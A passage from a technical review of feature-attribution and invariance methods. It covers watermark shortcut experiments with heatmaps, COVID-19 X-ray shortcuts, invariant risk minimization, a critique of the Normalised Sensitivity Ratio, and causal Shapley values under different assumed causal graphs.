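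The averages and standard errors in the paper's supplement allow an estimate of the difference for watermarked images alone. For every method except Deconvolution, RIW is about 0.7 to 1 standard deviations higher with the confounded networks than with the balanced ones, a difference that accounts for roughly 10 to 20% of the variation. If the values are normally distributed, a random watermarked image has a higher RIW with the confounded networks than another has with the balanced networks about 69 to 76% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For Deconvolution, the difference is 0.15 for dogs but only 0.02 for cats.

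These estimates are probably too optimistic for a user with a single network, because Clark and colleagues first averaged the RIW of each image over five networks. The same averaging affects their significance tests. The p-values are below 10⁻¹⁶, but they are based on 1,440 images and only five networks per setting, all from one split of the data, so they don't establish that another five networks would show the same difference. The agreement between methods adds little evidence of this, because all the methods explained the same networks.

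Still, the direction is the same for all five methods, and it matches what informativeness predicts. A comparison over many images might therefore detect a shortcut that a single heatmap can't reveal. But an engineer who suspects a watermark would most naturally compare her network with one trained on clean photographs. With Integrated Gradients, the average RIW is 2.38 for the clean networks and 1.85 for the confounded ones, so the network with the shortcut would look safer. The comparison gives the right answer only if the reference is a balanced network, which she can't train without already knowing about the watermark.

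This is also a problem for more elaborate procedures. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) presents a method that uses attribution maps to look for shortcuts across a whole dataset, and calls the resulting evidence correlational. Clark and colleagues recommend re-examining procedures built on attributions. Averaging thousands of maps removes random noise but keeps any bias toward bright objects that all the maps share.

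### Do the clean networks ignore the watermark?

In the table, the clean networks have high RIW even though their training images had no watermarks, so a watermark can't have been informative during training. The behavioural check shows that watermarks do affect these networks. Their AUROC falls from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half of the images have a watermark and 0.85 on confounded data, so the high RIW scores aren't necessarily false.

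The second drop, in AUROC on confounded data, suggests that the watermark moves the output towards "cat" on average, although the result varied a good deal between networks. If watermarks only made the animals harder to see, it shouldn't matter much whether they mostly appear on dogs.

So a high score for the watermark may accurately reflect how much the model relies on it. Training pushed the balanced networks to disregard the watermark, but not the clean networks, whose training images had none. Training without watermarks doesn't produce a network that ignores them, so it is a poor control for reliance, although it is a good control for informativeness.

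Salience and reliance are hard to separate here because a bright object can both stand out in the image and influence the network. Clark and colleagues had every test image with and without the watermark, so they could have measured how much the watermark changed each network's output and checked whether the RIW was higher where the change was larger. AUROC is a coarse substitute because it depends only on how the images are ranked, so a shift shared by all of them does not change it.

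The balanced networks provide better evidence for salience. Their AUROC is 0.89 on every kind of data, so the watermark hardly affects how well they separate cats from dogs, but its RIW is still about 1.7. This isn't conclusive, because these networks might use the watermark as a suppressor, in which case a score that measures reliance on single pixels should not be zero.

Taking absolute values also hides such cases. Suppose four watermark pixels have scores of +3, −3, +2 and −2. They sum to zero, so the watermark as a whole neither raises nor lowers the output, but their average absolute score is 2.5. The RIW counts this watermark as equally important to one whose scores have the same sizes but all push towards "dog". In the confounded networks, the scores should tend to agree in sign, so a signed sum might have separated the two settings better, but the paper doesn't report one. In a checklist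 for attribution studies, Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state such transformations along with their definition of a feature. However, many heatmaps show absolute values, so the RIW is a fair measure of what their viewers see.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, did keep the signs. They divide each image into named segments, such as "mane" or "watermark", average the signed scores within each segment and only then take the absolute value, so that positive and negative scores cancel. In one experiment they put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and trained networks to distinguish zebras from horses. The watermark ranked higher among the segments when more of the training zebras had one. In one of their summaries, its average score was 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the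 hooves.

This result predates Clark and colleagues' experiment and suggests the opposite, but the two designs differ in more than how they treat signs. Hinns and Martens varied how many zebras had a watermark and never put one on a horse. They had no balanced setting, so a rising rank can't show whether the scores respond to information about the class or to familiarity with the watermark.

Another experiment used photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing, in which the training data tie each action to a typical background. A second network was also trained on photographs with other backgrounds. Its heatmaps gave more importance to the person in all three actions, and generally less to rock, water and sea, than the first network's did. No one pasted anything into these images, so a logo's brightness can't explain the difference. However, the second network's training also included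 random cropping and flipping, so the backgrounds weren't the only change.

### The same photographs with inverted colours

To separate brightness from edges, Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the same photographs but inverted the colour values, so that 0 was the brightest and 1 the darkest. This leaves the information in the pictures and the strength of the edges unchanged. The new networks also behaved almost the same as the original ones. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on data like their training data and 0.78 on balanced data.

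With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the RIW in all three settings. With Integrated Gradients, it lowered the RIW for confounded and balanced networks but made no visible difference for clean ones. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave higher RIW values when the watermark was present.

A one-pixel model shows why. Suppose that its output is w times the pixel's brightness, and that a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.9. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the pixel a score of 0.9·w. If the colours are inverted, the stored value x is 0.1, and a model that computes w − w·x gives the same output as the first model for every picture. With the same baseline, the pixel's score is now −0.1·w, which is nine times smaller in absolute value.

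The baseline changed. A baseline of zero is a black image under the usual encoding and a white one under the inverted encoding. A white watermark differs greatly from a black image but hardly differs from a white one. Both scores can be correct answers to different questions, and viewers can rarely tell from a heatmap which question it answers. LRP-ε depends on the encoding in a similar way because it divides the output in proportion to each input's value times its weight, so an input of zero receives nothing.

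This kind of problem was already known. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions attributions that change when someone transforms the input in a way that has no effect on the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues also knew that the black background in a video game would receive no relevance, and they used a different rule in the lowest layer to avoid this. Clark and colleagues deliberately kept their software's default settings, arguing that users can't tune a method to highlight the right features without knowing what those are. That is a good reason not to optimize a method against known answers, but a grey or average-image baseline requires no such knowledge and would have been a useful addition.

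The inverted colours are strong evidence that the RIW of these three methods depends on an arbitrary choice of encoding. They are weaker evidence for salience in the everyday sense, because a white logo on a photograph is equally conspicuous to a person under both encodings, yet the three methods no longer gave it extra importance. For those methods, "large input values" describes the cause better than "salience". Edges could still explain the results for Deconvolution and LRP-αβ. One passage in the paper reports higher values for LRP-αβ in all three settings, but another mentions only the confounded and clean networks. If the second is right, LRP-αβ did distinguish confounded from balanced training here.

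### Dark animals and bright vehicles

A second study changed the whole image instead of adding a watermark. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. They first gave all images the same distribution of lightness, with an average of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal photographs to an average of 0.33 and brightened half of the vehicle photographs to an average of 0.67. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter.

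The shortcut was even stronger than the watermark. The confounded networks had an AUROC of 0.97 on confounded data but only 0.64 on balanced data. The other networks scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on every dataset.

This time the measure was the average absolute score of the lightness channel divided by the average over all three channels. In the confounded data, darkness indicates an animal just as brightness indicates a vehicle. A method that tracks informativeness should therefore give lightness a higher score in both dark and bright images, but only for the confounded networks.

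Four of the five methods instead gave lightness higher scores in bright images than in dark ones, for all networks. This is again to be expected from methods that measure the distance from black, because a darker image is closer to the baseline. A mid-grey baseline might have revealed the pattern that the experiment was designed to detect, because dark and bright images are equally far from it. The gap in scores between dark and bright images was also wider for the confounded networks, especially with LRP-αβ.

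Deconvolution was the exception. With balanced and clean networks, its scores for lightness didn't noticeably differ between dark, normal and bright images. With confounded networks, they were slightly but significantly higher for both dark and bright images. This is the pattern expected if the scores reflect informativeness, and it came from a method that doesn't multiply by the input. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this is the desired behaviour. But deconvolution was among the worst methods at distinguishing confounded from balanced training in the watermark study, so it is hardly a general remedy.

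### The horse again

The new results don't overturn the finding that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the copyright tag, because that finding rests on the edited images. But they weaken the idea that the heatmap alone revealed this reliance. Anyone who looks at enough heatmaps will find some that highlight a tag, and some of those will come from networks with no shortcut.

However, Clark and colleagues don't address evidence in the original study against a pure salience effect. The neural network received the same tagged photograph as the Fisher vector classifier, but its heatmap didn't highlight the tag, and neither its heatmap nor its prediction changed when the tag was removed. The tag was equally bright and sharp for both models, so salience alone can't explain the difference.

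The comparison is imperfect because the two heatmaps come from different versions of LRP. For the network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP-αβ with the same parameters as Clark and colleagues. For the Fisher vector classifier, they used LRP-ε in the upper layers and then spread each patch's score evenly over its pixels. That last step doesn't depend on a pixel's own brightness, so the effect behind the inverted-colour results probably doesn't explain the horse heatmap, though the tag's edges might. The network was also pretrained on a large and varied collection of photographs, which may have taught it to ignore tags. Clark and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and tested only one architecture per study, so we don't know whether their watermark would score as high in a pretrained network.

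Lapuschkin and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a retraining comparison. They trained networks to play the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and saved 200 snapshots of each network during training. They computed LRP heatmaps for every snapshot on the same recorded frames. For each object, they divided the average relevance of its pixels by the average relevance over the whole frame, the same kind of ratio as the RIW.

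The ball became important first and the paddle soon after. After about 40 to 50 rounds of training, the relevance score rose for the gaps at the sides of the wall, where skilled players dig a tunnel to get the ball behind the bricks. The networks started to dig tunnels at the same time. Six training runs showed the same order. In a smaller network that never learned to dig, the relevance of the gaps stayed low.

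Clark and colleagues suggest that objects in such games get high scores because they stand out against a plain background. That could explain why the ball scores high at any one stage of training, but not why scores on identical frames change as training proceeds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that LRP can track large changes in what a network does. The choice of method still mattered a great deal, since plain gradient maps gave the gaps no weight at any stage.

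Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the watermark experiment or a detailed reply to it. The closest later work avoids pixel scores. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) find the part of an image that shows a concept, such as a smile, hide it and record how much the predicted probability changes. Scores from TCAV, the concept-based method, agreed only weakly with these changes, with rank correlations between 0.19 and 0.32 on photographs of celebrities' faces and between 0.03 and 0.12 on photographs of everyday scenes.

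Tokas and colleagues calculated their reference values by blacking out the region in question, but a black patch is a conspicuous shape that the network may never have seen. The clean networks reacted to the watermark, so an unfamiliar shape can change the output by itself. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the patch and not from the missing smile.

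## Data from several sites: do attributions hold when the environment shifts?

Clark and colleagues confounded their dataset on purpose by choosing which animals got a watermark, but hospitals and researchers can confound one just as thoroughly by accident. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. Images of COVID-19 cases were scarce, so they often took the positive cases from one source and the negative cases from another.

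DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system and tested it in a new *environment*, meaning a source of data, such as a hospital or a period, whose distribution differs from that of other sources. A journal version followed in 2021. They combined four public collections into two datasets:

| | COVID-19 positive | COVID-19 negative |
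|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 X-rays from figures in papers and assorted websites | 112,120 X-rays from the NIH |
| Dataset II | 1,596 X-rays from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 X-rays from one hospital in Valencia |

Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on new images from Dataset I but lost half of their performance on Dataset II. ("Half" presumably refers to the part of the AUC above 0.5, the score for guessing.) Simpler models lost as much. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so it probably did not arise from many infected patients in Dataset II having normal-looking lungs, which would make the task harder there.

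They had expected Dataset II to be the better training set because its images came from a single region and were published by a single research team. But networks trained on it also performed well on test images from the same dataset and poorly on images from elsewhere. Even with the shared region, the source of an image still reveals the diagnosis in Dataset II, as it does in the other dataset. The negative cases in Dataset II also came from a different period than the positive ones.

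Janizek, quoted by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, says this is hard to repair because techniques for reducing a network's reliance on the data source work when source and disease are loosely associated, but fail when the association is perfect. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, he and DeGrave recommend that every participating institution supply both positive and negative cases. Janizek adds that changing the network's architecture made little difference in their tests, while changing the data made a large difference.

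### What the heatmaps added

The drop in performance suggests that the networks used shortcuts, but it doesn't show which ones. To find out, DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, in this case COVID-negative images from the training data. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image, the markers for left and right, and arrows that someone had drawn on the published figures.

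DeGrave and colleagues justify using Expected Gradients by a guarantee that it scores important pixels and doesn't score unimportant ones. It doesn't score unimportant pixels, but it can miss important ones because gradients can cancel along the path from baseline to image. Like Integrated Gradients, it also favours pixels that differ from the baseline, so a highlighted marker is weak evidence by itself that the model relies on the marker.

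Edited images provide better evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only about four raised the odds for the negative image as much. Both images had a marker before and after the swap, so conspicuousness alone can't explain why the odds moved in opposite directions. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tend to be in the positive cases, also raised the predicted odds.

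They also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It changed markers and image borders, but also the opacity of the lungs. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class. This shows that the classifiers use something the network altered, but not whether it was the markers or the lungs.

A test on outside data can miss a shortcut that works in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to recognize a patient's sex, or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, also performed well on the other dataset. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a detector could use it without losing accuracy. They conclude from this that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining half came from such shortcuts.

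A heatmap that highlights the right areas doesn't prove that a model is good. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux describe a system whose LRP heatmaps matched areas that radiologists consider relevant, but their experiments still pointed to a bias between databases.

### The invariance argument

Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut because the marker's relation to the disease changes from one place to the other. The general argument goes as follows:

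1. The data come from several known environments, which differ in how common certain features are or in how features go together.
2. The outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere. For example, smoking damages lungs by the same mechanism in every city.
3. A spurious association depends on other circumstances, such as which patients a hospital sends for an X-ray, and these can differ between environments.
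4. So if the relation between a set of features and the outcome varies between environments, that set is not the complete set of direct causes.

The argument does not work in reverse, because a relation that stays the same may still be spurious if the environments share the confounder, as with sex in the X-ray example. It also applies only to complete sets of causes, not to each cause by itself. If smoking and asbestos both cause a disease, the risk among smokers will differ between towns with and without asbestos, even though smoking is a cause in both.

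*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang et al., 2020) gives an example with beer reviews, in which the target Y is whether the reviewer liked the smell. X₁ is what the review says about the smell, X₂ is its overall verdict, and X₃ is what it says about the taste. All are positive or negative. In the causal graph, X₁ influences Y, Y influences X₂, and X₃ depends on X₁ and X₂. In the first environment, X₁ is positive in half of the reviews, and each feature predicts Y correctly 90% of the time.

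In the second environment, which might be another brand of beer, 60% of the reviews have a positive X₁, and nothing else about the process changes. Of 1,000 reviews, 580 now have a positive Y. The overall verdict, X₂, is positive in 522 of these and in 42 of the other 420. Y is therefore positive in 522 of the 564 reviews with a positive verdict, or 92.6%, up from 90%. Among reviews with a positive X₃, the proportion rises to 91.2%, while among those with a positive X₁ it is still 90%. The shift in the cause reveals the two features that aren't causes, but the changes are small. Detecting the change for X₂ reliably would take about 1,900 reviews with a positive verdict from each brand.

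However, the verdict has not become less reliable. It still matches Y in 90% of all reviews, and its predictive value changed only because a positive Y became more common. This is a serious complication for diagnosis, because a white patch in the lung, like the verdict, is an effect and not a cause. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital, the same patch implies a higher probability of disease there, and by this argument we would reject the patch along with the hospital tag. Comparing equal numbers of sick and healthy patients at each hospital would fix this, provided that the disease looks the same everywhere. But we would then be looking for features that the disease affects in the same way at every site, rather than for causes.

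### Building invariance into a model

*Invariant causal prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) searches for the causes directly. It fits a predictive model to every subset of the features and tests whether the errors have the same distribution in all environments. It then reports the features shared by all the subsets that pass. The search soon takes a lot of computation, since 12 features already have 4,096 subsets.

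*Invariant risk minimization*, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a model under a similar condition. Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, state it as follows, where Φ turns the inputs into a new representation, w is a set of weights on that representation, and Rₑ is the average error in environment e:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w·Φ), subject to: w minimizes Rₑ(w·Φ) in every environment e

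The condition requires the same weights to be optimal in every environment. If a hospital tag strongly predicts pneumonia in one environment and is uninformative in another, its best weight is large in the first and zero in the second. No single weight is optimal in both, so Φ has to leave the tag out.

Both methods need access to training. They can produce a better model, but they can't explain one that someone has already trained.

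Chang and colleagues extend the idea to explanations by training three networks together. The first selects a short passage from each review, and the other two predict the review's score from that passage. One of these two predictors also receives the review's environment as input. If this input improves its predictions, the relation between the passage and the score differs across environments, and training penalizes the first network for selecting that passage.

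Chang and colleagues tested a new method by planting a comma or a full stop in 25,000 film reviews. The planted mark matched the reviewer's opinion 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% and 30% in the two halves of the test set. An older method, which selects the most predictive passage, included the mark in 78% of the test reviews and was 72% accurate. The new method never included the mark and was 87% accurate. Both methods were tuned on reviews in which the mark was uninformative, which requires knowing about the shortcut.

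They also tried the method on real beer reviews without planting anything in them. They grouped the reviews into environments by how closely a beer's ratings for different qualities agreed. When each method selected 20 words to explain the rating for appearance, 58% of the new method's words came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 14% and 16% for two older methods.

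However, these passages don't explain an existing model. The predictors receive only the passage as input, so leaving out the comma produces a model that can't use it. That may be preferable in practice, but an auditor can't use these passages to find out whether a finished classifier relies on punctuation.

Dhurandhar and colleagues' method, LINEX, explains models that are already trained. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the predictions for slightly altered copies of an input, but it does so in two "environments" and compares the weights. A feature scores zero if its two weights have opposite signs, and otherwise gets the smaller of the two. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a score of 0.4, while 0.3 and −0.2 give 0.

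LINEX draws its two environments at random from the same set of altered copies of the input, not from different hospitals or periods. It removes scores that depend on which copies were sampled or on a function that switches between rising and falling near the input. If a network consistently relies on a hospital tag, the tag's score has the same sign in both samples, so LINEX keeps it. In the paper's tests of accuracy and stability, LINEX did better than similar methods in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in five. This is evidence that its explanations are more stable, but the invariance argument requires real-world environments that differ.

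### The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a way to use real environments without retraining. They want to sort the features of a finished model into causal and spurious ones by how much the model's sensitivity to each feature varies from site to site. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose one environment as the reference.
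2. In every other environment e, replace feature j in each case with values drawn at random from the reference environment and leave the other features as they are. Let Cⱼ(e) be the average absolute change in the model's output.
3. Divide the variance of these averages by their squared mean:

NSRⱼ = variance of Cⱼ(e) over e / (mean of Cⱼ(e) over e)²

This ratio is the squared coefficient of variation, which doesn't depend on the units of the output. Vlontzos and colleagues assume that the causal features have the same distribution in every environment and that the spurious features shift, for instance because one hospital's equipment gives higher readings. The ratio should then be zero for causal features and positive for spurious ones.

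For a linear model, Cⱼ(e) is the size of the feature's weight times the average distance between a value from e and a value from the reference. If both are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and their means differ by a, this average distance is

δ(a) = (2σ/√π)·exp(−a²/4σ²) + a·erf(a/2σ)

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 at 0 towards 1. For σ = 1, δ is 1.13 if the means are equal, 1.40 if they are 1 apart and 2.10 if they are 2 apart.

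For example, a spurious feature might have a mean 1 unit from the reference in one environment and 2 units in another. Its averages per unit of weight are then 1.40 and 2.10, with a mean of 1.75. The ratio of their variance to their squared mean is 0.35²/1.75² = 0.04, or 0.08 with the sample variance specified in the paper's practical instructions. A causal feature with the same distribution in both environments has an average of 1.13 in each, so its ratio is 0.

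The weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Vlontzos and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the ratio can detect a spurious feature even if its weight is small. But it also means the ratio contains no information about a linear model except that the weight isn't zero. Someone could compute it from the features alone, without the outcome. The invariance argument is about whether the relation between a feature and the outcome changes, while the ratio measures whether the feature's own distribution changes. Using the ratio to identify spurious features therefore relies on the assumption that only spurious features shift.

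The paper's opening example shows how wide the gap is. A hospital's model for predicting readmissions relies on the day of the week, because the hospital's policy concentrated severe cases on weekends, and the model fails at a partner hospital with a different policy. If the policy doesn't also change how many patients arrive on each day, weekdays are distributed the same way at both hospitals, and a linear model's ratio for the weekday will be close to zero. The ratio would also miss the difference between Clark and colleagues' confounded and balanced photographs, because half the images in each set have a watermark.

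A small calculation makes the difference between reliance and usefulness clearer. Suppose that at each of three hospitals half of the patients have pneumonia and half of the X-rays carry a tag, and that a network predicts pneumonia exactly when it sees the tag. The hospitals differ only in how often tag and disease go together. Redrawing the tag at random then has these effects:

| Hospital | Tag matches diagnosis | Predictions that change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
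|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% | −40 |

The network relies on the tag equally at all three hospitals, so a score based only on its outputs should stay the same across them, even though the tag is spurious. The loss in accuracy, a form of permutation importance, reveals the problem because it uses the diagnoses. Vlontzos and colleagues allow permutation importance as a substitute in their formula, but the three losses here average to zero, so the ratio would be undefined. It would be better to look at the losses themselves.

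Even then, variation in a feature's attribution across sites is only a reason to suspect that the relation is spurious. If nearly every patient at one hospital has a fever, shuffling the temperature readings there barely lowers the model's accuracy, even if fever is a good sign of disease.

### When the ratio fails

Vlontzos and colleagues are open about the conditions under which their method breaks down. The figures below continue the example with unit spread.

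| Condition | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only two environments | the ratio is always 0 | one environment is the reference, and the single remaining average has no variance |
| Symmetric shifts | a spurious feature gets 0 | means 1 unit above and 1 unit below the reference both give 1.40 |
| Weak shifts | the ratio almost vanishes | shifts of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.000014 |
| Mixed features | the ratio shrinks | the average of a causal and an independent spurious feature gets 0.017 |
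| Causal features that shift | a causal feature gets a positive ratio | a cause that shifts by 1 and 2 units gets 0.04, like a spurious feature |

Symmetric shifts are the easiest to deal with. If three hospitals have means of −1, 0 and 1, the method fails with the middle one as the reference, but with the lowest one as the reference, the distances are 1 and 2 and the ratio is 0.04 again. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest trying every environment as the reference and keeping the highest ratio. This solves the problem whenever there are at least three environments and their means aren't all equal, but it increases the risk of flagging a causal feature by chance.

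For weak shifts, the ratio is roughly proportional to the fourth power of the shift, so halving the shift divides the ratio by about 16. In the paper's simulations, sampling noise alone gave causal features ratios between 0.0001 and 0.0003, well above the 0.000014 in the table.

The paper applies the same fourth-power rule to mixed features and states that a half-causal feature keeps only a sixteenth of its ratio. In the example, it keeps more than two-fifths (0.017 out of 0.040). Mixing halves the shift, but averaging two independent features also reduces the spread, and the rule holds only when the shift is small compared with the spread. Mixed features are therefore less of a problem for the method than its inventors believe.

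Causal features that shift are a much bigger problem. Hospitals differ in the age and health of their patients as well as in their equipment, so the ratio can't distinguish an older population from a badly calibrated scanner. In Chang and colleagues' example, a shift in the cause exposed the other features, but here such a shift makes the cause look spurious. Vlontzos and colleagues advise checking that the supposed causal features have stable averages, but this requires some idea of which features are causal, which the method is supposed to find out.

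They also compare the ratio with simplified, one-feature versions of the two older methods. With means of −1, 1 and 1, the version of invariant risk minimization should detect nothing, because it responds to the squares of the means, which are all 1. The ratio separated causal from spurious features perfectly in simulations of this case. With means of 1, −1 and 0 and the last environment as the reference, the ratio had an AUROC of only 0.47, while the invariant risk minimization version reached 1.00. Choosing a different reference would have avoided this failure too.

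The ratio also had an AUROC of 1.00 when there were at least five environments and the shifts between them were at least as large as the spread within each one. The simulated data satisfied all the assumptions, so this result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that hospital data satisfy those assumptions.

### Bicycles and wine

Vlontzos and colleagues tested the ratio on two public datasets. One contains 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, with 12 features. Following earlier work, they labelled eight features as causal, including temperature, humidity and the hour, and four (season, month, weekday and year) as non-causal. The other covers 6,497 wines, with six of 11 features labelled as causes of quality. They ranked the features from most to least causal and counted the share of causal features among the top seven. They also report the AUROC for separating causal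 from non-causal features.

Most features in both datasets are labeled "causal", so even a random ranking has high precision. The first row, which is not in the paper, gives the expected results for a random ranking.

| Ranking | Bicycles, precision | Bicycles, AUROC | Wine, precision | Wine, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Ratio, linear model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
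| Ratio, SHAP values | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Ratio, permutation importance | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Ratio, all three combined | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| LASSO weights | 0.58 | 0.51 | not reported | not reported |

The best precision for bicycles is 0.75, which corresponds to 5.25 causal features in the top seven, compared with an average of 4.67 for a random ranking. A random ranking places at least five causal features in the top seven 58% of the time and at least six 15% of the time. The AUROC of 0.69 is about one standard deviation above chance for so few features. For wine, the best precision is 0.57, compared with 0.55 expected from a random ranking, and three of the four AUROCs are below the chance level of 0.5.

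The paper emphasizes that the ratio beats LASSO, a linear regression that shrinks small weights to zero, by 17 points on bicycles. But a random ranking would also have beaten LASSO, by half that margin.

Some of the paper's counts contradict each other. It reports that the method put six of the eight causal features in the top seven, which would be a precision of 0.86, not the reported 0.75. Six out of eight is 0.75, so the authors may have confused precision with recall, the share of all causal features found. A precision of 0.75 would mean 5.25 causal features in the top seven, as would the reported F1 score of 0.70, which combines precision and recall.

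The paper also reports that a significance test classified ten of the 12 features correctly, with four false negatives and no false positives. These figures are inconsistent, because four errors leave only eight correct answers. The test assumes that a feature is causal and looks for evidence that it is spurious, so four false negatives would mean that it missed all four non-causal features, the same result as declaring every feature causal without testing.

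The choice of environments raises further doubts. In the bicycle data, each of the five environments covers different months, so temperature shifts between them by 6 to 9 °C. Yet temperature is labelled causal, and the method requires that causal features not shift. The weekday is labelled non-causal, but its distribution hardly shifts, because any group of months contains about the same number of Mondays and Sundays. According to the paper's own theory, the ratio should misclassify both features. For wine, Vlontzos and colleagues formed the environments by colour and density. Density is one of the 11 features, so it shifts by construction, whatever its relation to quality.

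The permutation version also departs from the method's stated purpose, which is to audit one finished model. It trains a separate random forest, a collection of decision trees, in each environment and compares each feature's importance across the forests. Some of the differences in importance may therefore arise because the forests learned different things. The SHAP version was sensitive to tuning. With forests of a fixed depth, its precision on the bicycle data was 0.66, the same as chance. It rose to 0.75 only after Vlontzos and colleagues adjusted the forests to fit the data less closely.

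## One model, several causal graphs: changing the assumed structure

In the bicycle data, Vlontzos and colleagues labelled temperature a cause of rentals and season a non-cause. But season affects temperature, so it could equally count as a cause that works through the weather. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) treats it this way for bicycle rentals in the same city. Its scores depend on a causal graph of the features, which the analyst must supply.

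This allows another kind of comparison, in which the graph changes but the model, data and input stay the same. A change in the scores therefore can't come from what the model relies on or from any association in the data.

### What stands in for a hidden feature

Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features can be revealed. Several versions exist, which differ in how they treat the hidden features or the orders. Below, v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in a set S are known.

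- *Marginal* values, called interventional SHAP in earlier sections, ignore the revealed features.
- *Conditional* values, as in conditional SHAP, use only cases that share the revealed values.
- *Causal* values draw them from the distribution that would result if someone set the revealed features to their values. According to the graph, this changes the effects of those features but not their causes.
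- *Asymmetric* values allow only orders in which causes come before their effects. Frye, Feige and Rowat, who proposed them, fill in hidden features as the conditional version does.

The causal version is v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" marks values set from outside. The conditional version is the same without the "do".

### One prediction under four graphs

Suppose a model takes two inputs, such as season (x₁) and temperature (x₂), but returns only the second, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₂. Both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the prediction is 1, compared with an average prediction of 0.

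Once x₂ is known, the prediction is 1 regardless of x₁. The only open question is the average prediction v when x₁ alone is known. If x₁ comes first, it gets v and x₂ gets 1 − v. If x₂ comes first, it gets 1 and x₁ gets 0. The averages over both orders are

φ₁ = v/2 and φ₂ = 1 − v/2

The marginal version averages x₂ over all cases, so v = 0 and the scores are 0 and 1. The conditional version averages x₂ only over cases with x₁ = 2, so v = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the scores are 0.8 and 0.2.

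The causal version requires the graph. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₁ to 2 moves the average of x₂ to 1.6, and the scores are again 0.8 and 0.2. If x₂ causes x₁, or a third variable causes both, setting x₁ has no effect on x₂, so v = 0 and the scores are 0 and 1.

The asymmetric version with x₁ first uses only that order, so x₁ gets the full 1.6 and x₂ gets 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The negative score means the temperature is lower than expected for the season.

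| Assumed graph | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → x₂ | 0 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.6 and −0.6 |
| x₂ → x₁ | 0 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| x₁ ← third variable → x₂ | 0 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| x₁ and x₂ influence each other | 0 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

All four graphs are compatible with the same correlation of 0.8, so an analyst could not tell them apart even with unlimited observations of x₁ and x₂. The causal score of 0.8 for x₁ therefore depends on the graph the analyst assumes.

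The marginal and conditional columns don't change, but interpreting them causally still requires assumptions about the graph. Heskes and colleagues prove that causal values equal marginal ones if hidden confounders account for all dependence between the features, and equal conditional ones if all the features influence each other. Someone who reads a marginal score as the effect of a change in the world has in effect assumed that all the dependence comes from hidden confounders.

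The assumed graph also changes the scores of suppressors. In the diabetes example, breakfast adds nothing to the predicted probability if it comes first and subtracts 37 points if it comes after glucose. An analyst who correctly draws an arrow from breakfast to glucose and uses asymmetric values allows only the first order. Breakfast then scores zero, which removes its misleading score, and glucose scores about −15. If the arrow is reversed, glucose scores +22 and breakfast scores −37, twice its misleading symmetric score.

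### Which arrows data can settle

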